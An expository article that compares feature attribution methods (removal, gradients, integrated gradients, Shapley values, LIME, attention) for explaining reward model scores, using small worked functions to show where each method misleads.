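# Do feature attribution methods show what a reward model responds to?

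## Reward models and the attribution methods applied to them

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a behaviour or a piece of text. Developers use one when nobody can write the goal as a formula. They fit the function to human judgements or to examples of good behaviour, then train a second system, the policy, to produce behaviour or text that scores highly. The policy can be a rule for choosing actions in a game or the language model that writes a chatbot's responses. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including anything the reward model scores highly by mistake, so developers have reason to inspect the scores before training a policy on them.

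A feature attribution method takes a single input and its score, and assigns a number, called an attribution, to each part of the input, such as each pixel of an image or each word of a text. The attribution is meant to show how much that part contributed to the score. Researchers usually draw the attributions as a heat map over the input, and a part with a large attribution is called a highlighted input. Most of these methods began as tools for explaining classifiers. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, and believed they were the first to do so.

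Whether such a heat map shows what the reward model responds to depends on which calculation produced it and on what "responds to" means.

### Scores for transitions and scores for text

In reinforcement learning an agent moves through a sequence of states. From state $s$ it takes action $a$ and arrives in state $s'$; this step is a transition, and a reward model for such a setting is a function $R(s, a, s')$ that scores one transition. Where the states are images, the input consists of pixels. Some models use fewer arguments: Michaud and colleagues trained reward models of the form $R(s, s')$ for simple grid mazes and $R(s')$ for Atari games. The policy does not maximise any single score. It maximises the expected value of a sum over the whole sequence,

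$$R(s_0,a_0,s_1)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the policy's target is the sum, a change in the score of one transition can cancel against a change in the score of another.

A language reward model gives a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes the usual construction. The developer takes a transformer language model and replaces its last layer, which would predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word), with a linear function that turns the final internal state into one number. The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which response someone preferred. Nobody supplies numerical scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule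 is the Bradley-Terry model, which Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, write in its exponential form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_1)}{\exp r(x,y_1) + \exp r(x,y_2)}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $\exp r(x,y_1)$ turns this into $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. If the scores are equal, each response has a probability of one half. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a probability of about 73%, and one that scores three points higher has a probability of about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ over the data, where $y_1$ is the preferred response.

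This formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding ten to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a language reward model has no natural zero. Several attribution methods nevertheless divide up a score as if its size were meaningful.

Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains the policy to write responses with high $r(x,y)$, usually with a penalty for drifting from its starting model. Process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the finished response, raise the same issues at each step.

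### The score, the preference and its merit

Michaud and colleagues give an example that separates three questions. A reward model learns about driving from observations of a human driver. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the reward model learns to reward braking when the indicator is on. Suppose a heat map highlights the indicator.

Anyone with access to the reward model can test whether the dashboard indicator light changes the score by switching the light off in the image, leaving the rest of the scene alone, and computing the score again. Testing whether the light changes which behaviour the model ranks higher takes more work, because it means comparing the scores of different behaviours. A policy learns from those comparisons, so if the light added the same amount to the scores for braking and driving on, the best action would stay the same even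 though the scores changed. Judging whether people want the higher-ranked behaviour requires someone who knows that drivers brake for pedestrians and not for dashboard lights, because calculations on the reward model can't determine this.

Attribution methods provide evidence about whether a reward model's score changes. Readers of heat maps often also take the result as evidence about the ordering of behaviours that follows from the score, and about the merit of that ordering. The concern here is only with the score and the ordering. An input must be able to change a score to change the ordering, but a change in score does not always change the ordering.

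### Removing an input, and estimating the removal from a gradient

Write $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ for the parts of an input, $r(z)$ for its score, and $z'$ for the baseline, the reference input that stands for absence: a blank image, a padding token, a vector of zeros. One small reward function can serve to compare all the methods:

$$r = 2a + bc, \qquad a = b = c = 1, \qquad \text{baseline } a' = b' = c' = 0$$

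For example, $a$ could be a correct answer, worth two points, and $b$ and $c$ could be a quotation and its source, together worth one point, but only if both are present. The score is 3 and the baseline score is 0.

The most direct method replaces one part of the input with its baseline value and computes the score again:

$$I_i = r(z) - r(z \text{ with } z_i \text{ replaced by } z'_i)$$

Researchers call this occlusion for images and token replacement or token removal for text. Removing $a$ lowers the score from 3 to 1, so $a$ receives 2. Removing $b$ or $c$ makes the product zero and lowers the score to 2, so each receives 1. The result is (2, 1, 1). These numbers are exact, but only for the change in score when one makes this particular replacement and leaves everything else in place.

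Methods that remove part of an input must also choose what to replace it with. Michaud and colleagues, working with Atari frames, blurred one region of the image at a time instead of blanking it. Blurring removes information about where an object is and, since their input stacked the four latest frames, about how it moves. A large value in their heat maps therefore shows that the reward is sensitive to losing this information, which is different from being sensitive to the object's disappearance. For text, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, replace each token with the padding token, reasoning that padding almost never occurs inside a response and so carries little content there. They compared padding with the end-of-response token, which they argue is a poor replacement because the reward also depends on whether a response is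 complete. Placing that token mid-sentence therefore adds a signal about completeness.

The main practical objection to removal is the amount of compute it takes. It needs one run of the network, a forward pass, for every part of the input, plus one for the original, so 500 tokens need 501 passes. An Atari input of the kind Michaud and colleagues used has four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so removing them one at a time is impractical. They blurred regions instead, but their reason was that what matters in a large image tends to be a block of pixels, and any single pixel may make no difference. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes outputs to a network's internal components instead of its inputs, and removal takes many passes there too. The paper notes that gradients cover all the variables in a single backward pass but may miss the ones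 with a causal effect.

The raw gradient is $\partial r / \partial z_i$, the rate at which the score changes as $z_i$ changes slightly with the other inputs held fixed. One forward and one backward pass compute it for every input. Michaud and colleagues computed it for every pixel of a transition. The gradient requires no baseline and does not estimate the effect of removing an input. In the example, $\partial r/\partial a = 2$, $\partial r/\partial b = c = 1$ and $\partial r/\partial c = b = 1$, so the result is again (2, 1, 1).

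To get from a rate of change to an estimate of removal, one multiplies by the distance to the baseline:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{z_i} r(z) \cdot (z_i - z'_i)$$

Wu and colleagues derive their method this way. They define a token's influence as the change in score when it is replaced. Computing this for a sequence of $N$ tokens would take $N$ forward passes, so they use the first-order Taylor approximation above, which takes one forward and one backward pass. The network represents each token as a vector, its embedding, so the formula uses an inner product, written as a dot, to combine that vector's many gradients into one number. *Grad2Reward* (2026) applies a closely related method, gradient times embedding, to a language model acting as judge. It explains the log-probability of the judge's verdict token, with the zero vector as an unstated baseline.

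The approximation is exact when the score is linear in $z_i$ all the way from the input to the baseline. In the example, the score is linear in each input when the other two are fixed, so gradient times difference gives (2, 1, 1), the same as removal. A trained network's score need not be linear in this way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example where the approximation fails, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x, 0)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ with baseline 0, the gradient is zero, so gradient times difference is also zero, although moving $x$ to the baseline would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

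### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy. In place of the gradient at the input alone, take the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r\big(z' + \alpha(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat-function case, the line from 0 to 2 passes through the stretch where $f$ is rising, so the average gradient is one half and the attribution is 1. In the example, $a = b = c = \alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ along the line. The gradient for $a$ is 2 everywhere. The gradient for $b$ equals $c$, which is $\alpha$ and averages one half from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives (2, 0.5, 0.5).

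A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the result within 5% of the correct total, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly non-linear translation network. This takes more computation than a single gradient, but for long inputs it can take far less than removal, because the number of steps does not depend directly on input length.

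What the method guarantees is completeness: the attributions add up to the score minus the baseline score,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IG}_i = r(z) - r(z')$$

Completeness follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the line. In the example, the attributions add up to the required total, $2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3$. The removal attributions (2, 1, 1) add up to 4, because $b$ and $c$ are each given the full point that is added only when both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness to check the arithmetic, and taking more steps if the total is off.

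Their advice on baselines transfers less well to reward models. They wrote about networks whose output lies between 0 and 1, and suggested a baseline whose output is near zero, so that one can ignore the baseline and read the attributions as dividing up the output itself. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, one can make any baseline's score zero by subtracting a constant from every score, without changing the model's preferences. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the baseline is neutral. Completeness still holds, because the constant cancels in $r(z) - r(z')$, but the attributions can only explain how a response compares with the particular baseline chosen.

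Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, which can be divided among the inputs in many ways. Sundararajan and colleagues tried to narrow these down with further axioms and argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides other sets of axioms that do single the method out. Such results establish which formula follows from which requirements, but not whether the attributions predict what happens when somebody edits the input. Arora and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that a method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how the output changes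 under nearby changes of the input. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.

### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time, in some order, to an input from which everything is absent, and noting how much the score rises as each arrives. An input's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. In the formula, $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present:

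$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

In the example, $a$ adds 2 whenever it arrives. The quotation $b$ adds 1 if it arrives after its source $c$, which happens in half of the orders, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are (2, 0.5, 0.5). They are also complete. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this property local accuracy. They prove that among methods that explain a score as a sum of one term per present input, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions: an absent input gets zero attribution, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

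Calculating exact Shapley values requires the score for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ tokens, which is more than a million forward passes for twenty tokens. Sampling some of the orders in which tokens can be added makes the calculation feasible, though each order takes $n$ passes. Each pass runs the model on a mixture of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in its training data.

Another difficulty is that $v(S)$ requires a score for a response with some words missing, which reward models do not provide. Lundberg and Lee define this score as the average over all inputs that share the present parts, each weighted by how probable it is given those parts. Nobody can compute that average for ordinary text, so they approximate it. If they assume that the inputs are independent, they can fill the gaps at random from the data. If they also assume that the model is linear, they can use a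 single average value instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that filling the gaps at random and filling them conditionally give the same answer only if the inputs are independent. Words in a sentence are far from independent, so two people who fill the gaps differently can report different Shapley values for the same response without either having made a mistake.

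LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The user generates many copies of the input with random parts removed, computes the score of each copy, and fits a linear function $g$ of the presence or absence of each part:

$$\min_g \sum_{m} \pi(m)\,\big(r(z_m) - g(m)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(m) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i m_i$$

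Here $m$ is a string of ones and zeros that records which parts are present, $z_m$ is the matching copy of the input, $\pi(m)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. Scoring each copy takes one forward pass. The claim is that $g$ is the best linear summary of the score over the sampled copies, under the chosen weights.

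LIME's coefficients depend heavily on how the copies are weighted. If least squares fits all eight on-off versions of $(a, b, c)$ without the penalty, and each removal multiplies a copy's weight by $w$, the coefficient is 2 for $a$ and $1/(1+w)$ for each of $b$ and $c$. With equal weights ($w = 1$), $b$ and $c$ get 0.5 each, which matches their Shapley values. As $w$ shrinks towards zero and only copies with one part missing still count, their coefficients rise to 1, as with single removal. Values of $w$ between 0 and 1 give every coefficient in between. With equal weights, the linear function also gives the full input a score of 2.75 instead of 3. Lundberg and Lee point out more generally that LIME's usual settings do not recover the Shapley values, but that a particular weighting that forces the fit to be exact for the full and empty inputs does. Their Kernel SHAP is LIME with that weighting,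 and it needs fewer model runs than sampling orders does for similar accuracy.

Koo and colleagues applied both methods to language reward models to turn the attributions into a training signal. They worked token by token, using a mask that hides tokens of the prompt and response.

### Attention weights

In a transformer, each position in the text gathers information from other positions. For every layer and every one of several parallel units called heads, the network computes a set of positive weights that sum to 1,

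$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$ is a vector computed at the receiving position, $k_i$ a vector computed at position $i$, and $d$ their length. Since the reward model's score comes from the state at the last token, one can take the attention from the last token to each earlier one and treat it as an attribution. The weights are a by-product of the forward pass and cost nothing extra.

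Attention weights are also the weakest evidence in this list of what affects the score. An attention weight is the share of one head's input that comes from position $i$. It does not measure a change in the score, and no step of the calculation links it to one, because later layers may multiply what came from position $i$ by a large number, a negative number or zero. Because the weights are all positive, they cannot distinguish a token that raised the score from one that lowered it. Koo and colleagues use attention as one of their signals, but they note, citing earlier work by Jain and Wallace, that attention on a token may not correlate with the output. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that attention is only one route by which a token influences the result. They were discussing recurrent networks, but transformers also pass information through other layers.

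The function $r = 2a + bc$ does not determine attention weights. Two transformers could compute this score identically for every input and still distribute their attention quite differently. Attention weights used as attributions therefore violate an axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires identical attributions for networks with identical outputs.

### The example under every method

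| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum | Cost for $n$ inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of one input | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | $n + 1$ forward passes |
| Raw gradient | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | one forward, one backward pass |
| Gradient times (input minus baseline) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | one forward, one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | typically 20 to 300 gradients |
| Shapley values | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | $2^n$ forward passes, fewer with sampling |
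| LIME | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 3 to 4 | one forward pass per copy |
| Attention weights | none | none | none | none | the original forward pass |

All the methods that return a value agree about $a$, which acts alone, but they disagree about $b$ and $c$, which act together. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree partly because of the choice of function, since both split a product of separate inputs equally among its factors. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ, in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the entire change to the first input because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

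Attribution methods often disagree this much outside textbook functions. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Those tasks involved ordinary predictive models, so the figure may not apply to reward models. The survey's explanation for the disagreement should still apply, because it is based on the methods' formulas. Every method depends on assumptions, set in advance, about what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, and which nearby inputs count.

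### Faithfulness to a stated intervention

It is therefore more useful to test what (2, 1, 1) and (2, 0.5, 0.5) each predict than to ask which is the true attribution. We can test a prediction with an intervention, which means actually changing the input and computing the score again. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires that the change in output implied by the attribution, $\hat\Delta$, be within $\xi$ of the observed change, $\Delta$, for every intervention in the family, so that $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$. Validity requires that the family contain only changes that training has prepared the model for.

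Agreement is easy to test on the example. To predict the effect of removing several inputs, subtract the sum of their attributions.

| Intervention | Actual change in score | Predicted by (2, 1, 1) | Predicted by (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $a$ | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Remove $b$ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Remove $b$ and $c$ | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Remove $c$ when $b$ is already absent | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
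| Remove all three | −3 | −4 | −3 |

When inputs are removed one at a time, (2, 1, 1) is faithful with no error and (2, 0.5, 0.5) is off by half a point. When the quotation and source are removed together, (2, 0.5, 0.5) has no error and (2, 1, 1) is off by one point. No method can produce attributions that are exact in both cases, because removing $b$ and $c$ separately requires attributions of 1 and 1, while removing them together requires attributions that sum to 1. Whenever inputs interact, one number per input cannot describe every intervention, so someone has to specify which interventions the numbers describe.

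Rescaling attributions can break their agreement with score changes, even when the original values agreed. *Grad2Reward* and Koo and colleagues pass their attributions through a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to 1. Wu and colleagues convert theirs to shares of the total absolute influence. The rescaled values may still rank tokens usefully for training, but they no longer predict the size of a score change, and a reader who sees them in a heat map cannot tell whether a highlighted word raised or lowered the score.

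Validity is harder to secure for language reward models. They are trained on complete responses, so a response with a padding token in place of a word mid-sentence is unlike their training data. Its score may reflect how the network extrapolates to odd inputs more than the role of the missing word. Madsen and colleagues address this by building a language model that is trained with masked tokens from the start, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. An auditor cannot do this with someone else's finished reward model, but rewriting the response into another natural one, with the feature in question changed, comes closer to a valid intervention than deletion does.

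Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions measure association relative to a chosen reference and become causal only under assumptions that authors seldom state. This warning needs a small qualification for reward models, because the network is available and anyone can edit its input and measure the causal effect on the score. Such an edit does not show the effect of a change in the world, such as a driver braking for a different reason, which would change many inputs at once.

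An attribution can be perfectly faithful to the score and still not show how the reward model ranks behaviours. Suppose that $a$ in the example were a property of the prompt instead of the response. Every response to that prompt would then earn the same two points from $a$. The attribution of 2 would exactly predict the effect of removing $a$, and $a$ would be the brightest spot on the heat map, but removing it would not change the Bradley-Terry probability for any pair of responses.

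## Why a highlighted input can leave the score unchanged

When $a$ belongs to the prompt, removing it at least changes the score. Attributions can also fail in a simpler way, when changing a highlighted input leaves the score unchanged. This can happen even if the calculation is right, because the attribution may correctly describe a different change from the one the reader has in mind, such as removing several inputs together or moving one input by a tiny amount. These cases are easy to check with small reward functions, where anyone can work out both the attribution and the effect of an edit by hand.

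### Redundant inputs

Suppose a reward model gives one point to any response that contains an apology, and a second apology earns nothing more. Let $a$ and $b$ record an apology at the start of the response and another at the end:

$$r = \min(1, a + b), \qquad a = b = 1, \qquad a' = b' = 0$$

The score is 1. Deleting either apology leaves it at 1, and deleting both lowers it to 0.

Integrated gradients follows a straight line along which $a = b = \alpha$, so $a + b = 2\alpha$. The score rises until $\alpha$ reaches one half and then stays flat. Each input's gradient is therefore 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, which averages 0.5. Shapley values also give each input 0.5, because the first apology added raises the score by one point, the second adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the orders. Someone who cuts the opening apology because the heat map highlights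 it would expect the score to fall by half a point, but the score does not change.

The raw gradient errs in the opposite direction. The function is flat at $a = b = 1$, so both slopes are zero, and so is gradient times difference. Removing one input at a time also gives (0, 0). A reader of these heat maps would conclude that the reward model ignores apologies, although the response gets its only point from them. LIME's attributions again depend on its weights: each apology gets 0.5 when all copies count equally and close to 0 when only copies missing a single part count.

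Two reasonable requirements force the equal split. Completeness makes the attributions add up to 1, and symmetry makes them equal, because the function treats $a$ and $b$ alike. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) lists both among the properties that integrated gradients and Shapley values share. In its defence, the equal split is meant to divide the credit for the whole difference between the response and the baseline, not to predict the effect of a single deletion. It is a sensible account of how the response earned its point, but it does not correctly predict what happens if one cuts the first sentence.

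The same problem arises when people use Shapley values to decide which variables to keep in a statistical model. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and $X_3$ plus noise gives the outcome. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ adds no information about the outcome, but it can still have a positive Shapley value because it is informative in the orders where it is added early. The paper therefore replaces the average over orders with a calculation designed to detect redundancy. In its setting, a Shapley value of zero guarantees that a variable is redundant. This guarantee does not hold for reward scores, because contributions to a score can be negative and cancel positive ones. With $r = a + b - 2ab$ at $a = b = 1$, each input adds 1 if it is added first and subtracts 1 if it is added second, so both Shapley values are zero, yet removing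 either input raises the score from 0 to 1.

To find redundant inputs, an auditor has to remove tokens in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the response. A response of 500 tokens has 124,750 pairs, and the redundant group may be larger than a pair. Arora and colleagues make the same point about a network's internal components, whose effects may not be additive, so that a complete causal account of $n$ components requires interventions on all $2^n$ subsets. An auditor can avoid most of these tests by using the meaning of the text to judge what to remove together, such as every apology.

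### Steep slopes and small changes

A gradient measures the slope of the score at one point. The slope can be large where the score hardly varies, as in

$$r = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The score is always within 0.01 of $x$, but its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which goes from −9 to 11 and back each time $x$ increases by about 0.006. A heat map of raw gradients could therefore show the input as strongly positive or strongly negative depending on the third decimal place of $x$. At $x = 1$ the slope is 6.62, so gradient times difference predicts that changing $x$ to a baseline of 0 lowers the score by 6.62. The score actually falls by 1.01.

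Integrated gradients should fix this, since completeness requires the attribution for a single input to be exactly 1.01. But the sum that approximates the integral can be wrong. Using twenty equally spaced gradients, at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, gives −0.66, which has the wrong sign, because those points are unrepresentative of the wave. The completeness check would expose the error.

Another remedy is SmoothGrad, one of the methods tested in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017). SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their attributions. For this function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 brings the average gradient to 1, given enough copies. But the user has to choose the amount of noise, and that choice determines how large a change in the input counts.

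The gradient describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the input, and it need not predict the effect of large ones. At $x = 1$, moving $x$ by a hundred-thousandth changes the score by about 6.62 times that amount. Such a change may be of interest for an image, because someone can alter a pixel slightly. In a text, the smallest possible edit replaces one token with another whose embedding is some distance away, so neither a writer nor a policy choosing its next token can make the tiny change that the gradient describes.

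A slope near zero can be just as misleading. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of $\log(1 + e^t)$, a smooth function that is almost flat when $t$ is very negative. At $t = -10$ its slope is about 0.00005, so a linear estimate of the increase from moving to $t = 5$ is 0.0007, but the actual increase is about 5.

HETA is meant to catch such cases by adding the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. This barely helps here, because the second derivative at $t = -10$ is as small as the slope, and including it raises the estimate only to 0.006. The paper's mathematical argument uses the second derivative at some unknown point between the two inputs, but the method computes it at the original input. HETA also masks each token and measures the change in the output, which can detect what the derivatives miss.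 Masking would still miss either of the two apologies, because masking only one does not change the output.

### Correlated inputs

The two ways of filling the gaps for Shapley values have names. Conditional Shapley values use what usually accompanies the known part, and interventional ones, which some papers call marginal, draw the rest from the data without regard to it:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[r(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[r(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

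Here $X$ is a random input from the data, $x_S$ the known part and $X_{\bar S}$ the remainder.

Let $x_1$ be 1 if a response cites a source and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if it ends with a reference list and 0 otherwise. In the training data, a response has both or neither, with equal probability, so $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The reward model's score depends only on the citation, with $r = x_1$. Janzing and colleagues work through this case, and for a response with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the two versions give the following results.

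| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only $x_2$ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0 |

The versions differ in the third row. An observer who knows that there is a reference list also knows that there is a citation, so the conditional score rises to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_2$ half of that rise, an attribution of 0.25. Yet the reward model does not use $x_2$, so deleting the reference list cannot change the score.

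Janzing and colleagues regard this as a plain error in the conditional version. They distinguish a property of an object in the world from the number fed into the program. Properties in the world may depend on one another, but anyone can set the program's inputs independently, and only those inputs cause its output. The right way to drop an input is therefore to break its link with the inputs that stay. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version, which Lundberg and Lee had used only as an approximation, is the correct quantity, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" it.

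Shapley values guarantee that a player that contributes nothing receives zero, but this guarantee applies to $v$, which is a function of which inputs are known, and not to $r$. The conditional $v$ depends on whether $x_2$ is known, so $x_2$ receives 0.25 even though $r$ does not depend on it.

Some arguments for conditional values are criticisms of the interventional version. To fill in the third row, the interventional version scores responses that have a reference list but no citation, which never occur in the data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program, default to the interventional version, which can inflate the apparent importance of correlated variables. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, warns of misleading conclusions when features depend strongly on one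 another. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional values, and argues that they reflect how the output depends on the information a feature carries, whether or not the formula mentions that feature.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the question, and they give an experiment for each side. In the one favoring interventional values, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default far more than following the conditional one. This follows almost directly from the formula, because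 a feature's interventional value in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and the edit removes that amount.

Their other experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a linear model that keeps only a few inputs. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones. That is useful to a biologist looking for the relevant genes, but not to someone asking what this particular model does. Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for most attempts to explain a model.

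*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, which uses the causal relations between features in the world. If adding a citation causes writers to add a reference list, then forcing $x_2$, the reference list, to 1 does not change $x_1$, and $x_2$ receives an attribution of 0. If adding a reference list instead causes writers to add a citation, $x_2$ receives 0.25 again. This method would suit someone deciding what to ask of a writer, but it requires causal knowledge that the reward model does not contain.

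The dispute has a clearer answer for reward models than it does in general, because a policy can produce responses unlike any in the training data. A second reward model, $r^* = 6x_1 - 5x_2$, gives the same scores as $r = x_1$ on the training data, where $x_1 = x_2$, so the conditional values are (0.25, 0.25) for both. The interventional values for $r^*$ are (3, −2.5). They show that $r^*$ penalises reference lists heavily, and a policy trained on it could raise its score from 1 to 6 by keeping the citation and dropping the list. Scoring combinations that never occur in the data is a weakness for describing the data, but it shows what a policy searching for high scores may reach.

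Conditional values are still useful for finding which responses tend to score well. In another test, Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of mortality, and conditional values still attributed part of the model's predictions to it because it correlates with features the model used. They suggest that the same effect could expose a model that relies on proxies for an attribute its developers deliberately excluded.

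### Reactions to a damaged input

Removing a word can produce an unfamiliar input and a misleading attribution, even when no features are correlated in the simple way described above. Suppose a reward model gives a sound response 5 points and takes off 2 if the text is garbled anywhere. Replacing the word "therefore" with a padding token garbles its sentence and lowers the score to 3, so the word receives an attribution of 2. Replacing it with "so" leaves the score at 5. Every other word whose removal breaks a sentence also receives 2, regardless of its meaning. The heat map correctly shows how padding affects the score, but not which words the model rewards.

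Shapley values divide the 2-point penalty for garbled text among the words, because they average each word's effect on the score over every order in which the words could be added. If a 100-word text counts as garbled until all its words are present, the last word added always restores the 2 points. Each word comes last in 1 of every 100 orders, so each receives 0.02.

Comparing words with each other cancels out the effect of deletion itself only if that effect is the same for every word, which is doubtful, since removing a verb usually damages a sentence more than removing an adverb. Blurring an image region raises a similar problem, because the blur both deletes an object and creates a smooth patch that the game never displays, and either could change the score. Comparing several replacements helps to separate the two effects. If padding lowers the score and three natural substitutes do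 not, the reward model is reacting to the padding. Sarpong and Commey include samples from the training data and, for text, a paraphrase of the sentence among the references that a method can use.

Integrated gradients averages the network's gradients over a path of unfamiliar inputs between a baseline and the real input. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dim photograph, which is at least recognisable, but the midpoint between a padding token's embedding and a word's embedding usually corresponds to no word. Researchers have proposed other paths, such as one through progressively sharper versions of an image or one supplied by a generative model. These make the intermediate inputs more natural, but they add another choice that affects the result.

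### A change of encoding that moves the heat map

Kindermans and colleagues showed that attributions can change although the model's behaviour does not. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1, reaching 98.3% accuracy. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. A neuron in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$. If a constant $m$ shifts the input, replacing the bias $b$ with $b - w^\top m$ cancels the shift exactly:

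$$w^\top(x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b$$

The two networks therefore differ only in this bias, and give the same outputs and gradients for corresponding images. An attribution method that depends only on the model's behaviour should return the same heat map for both.

Raw gradients passed this test. Gradient times input failed it, and a one-pixel reward shows why. If $r = 2x$ and $x = 1$, gradient times input is 2. After the shift, $u = x - 1 = 0$ and $r = 2u + 2$. The score and the gradient are both still 2, but gradient times input is now 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros failed for the same reason. It passed with a black image as the baseline, because the black image shifted with the data. When the constant added was a chequerboard pattern, integrated gradients failed with both baselines. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with whichever method it averaged.

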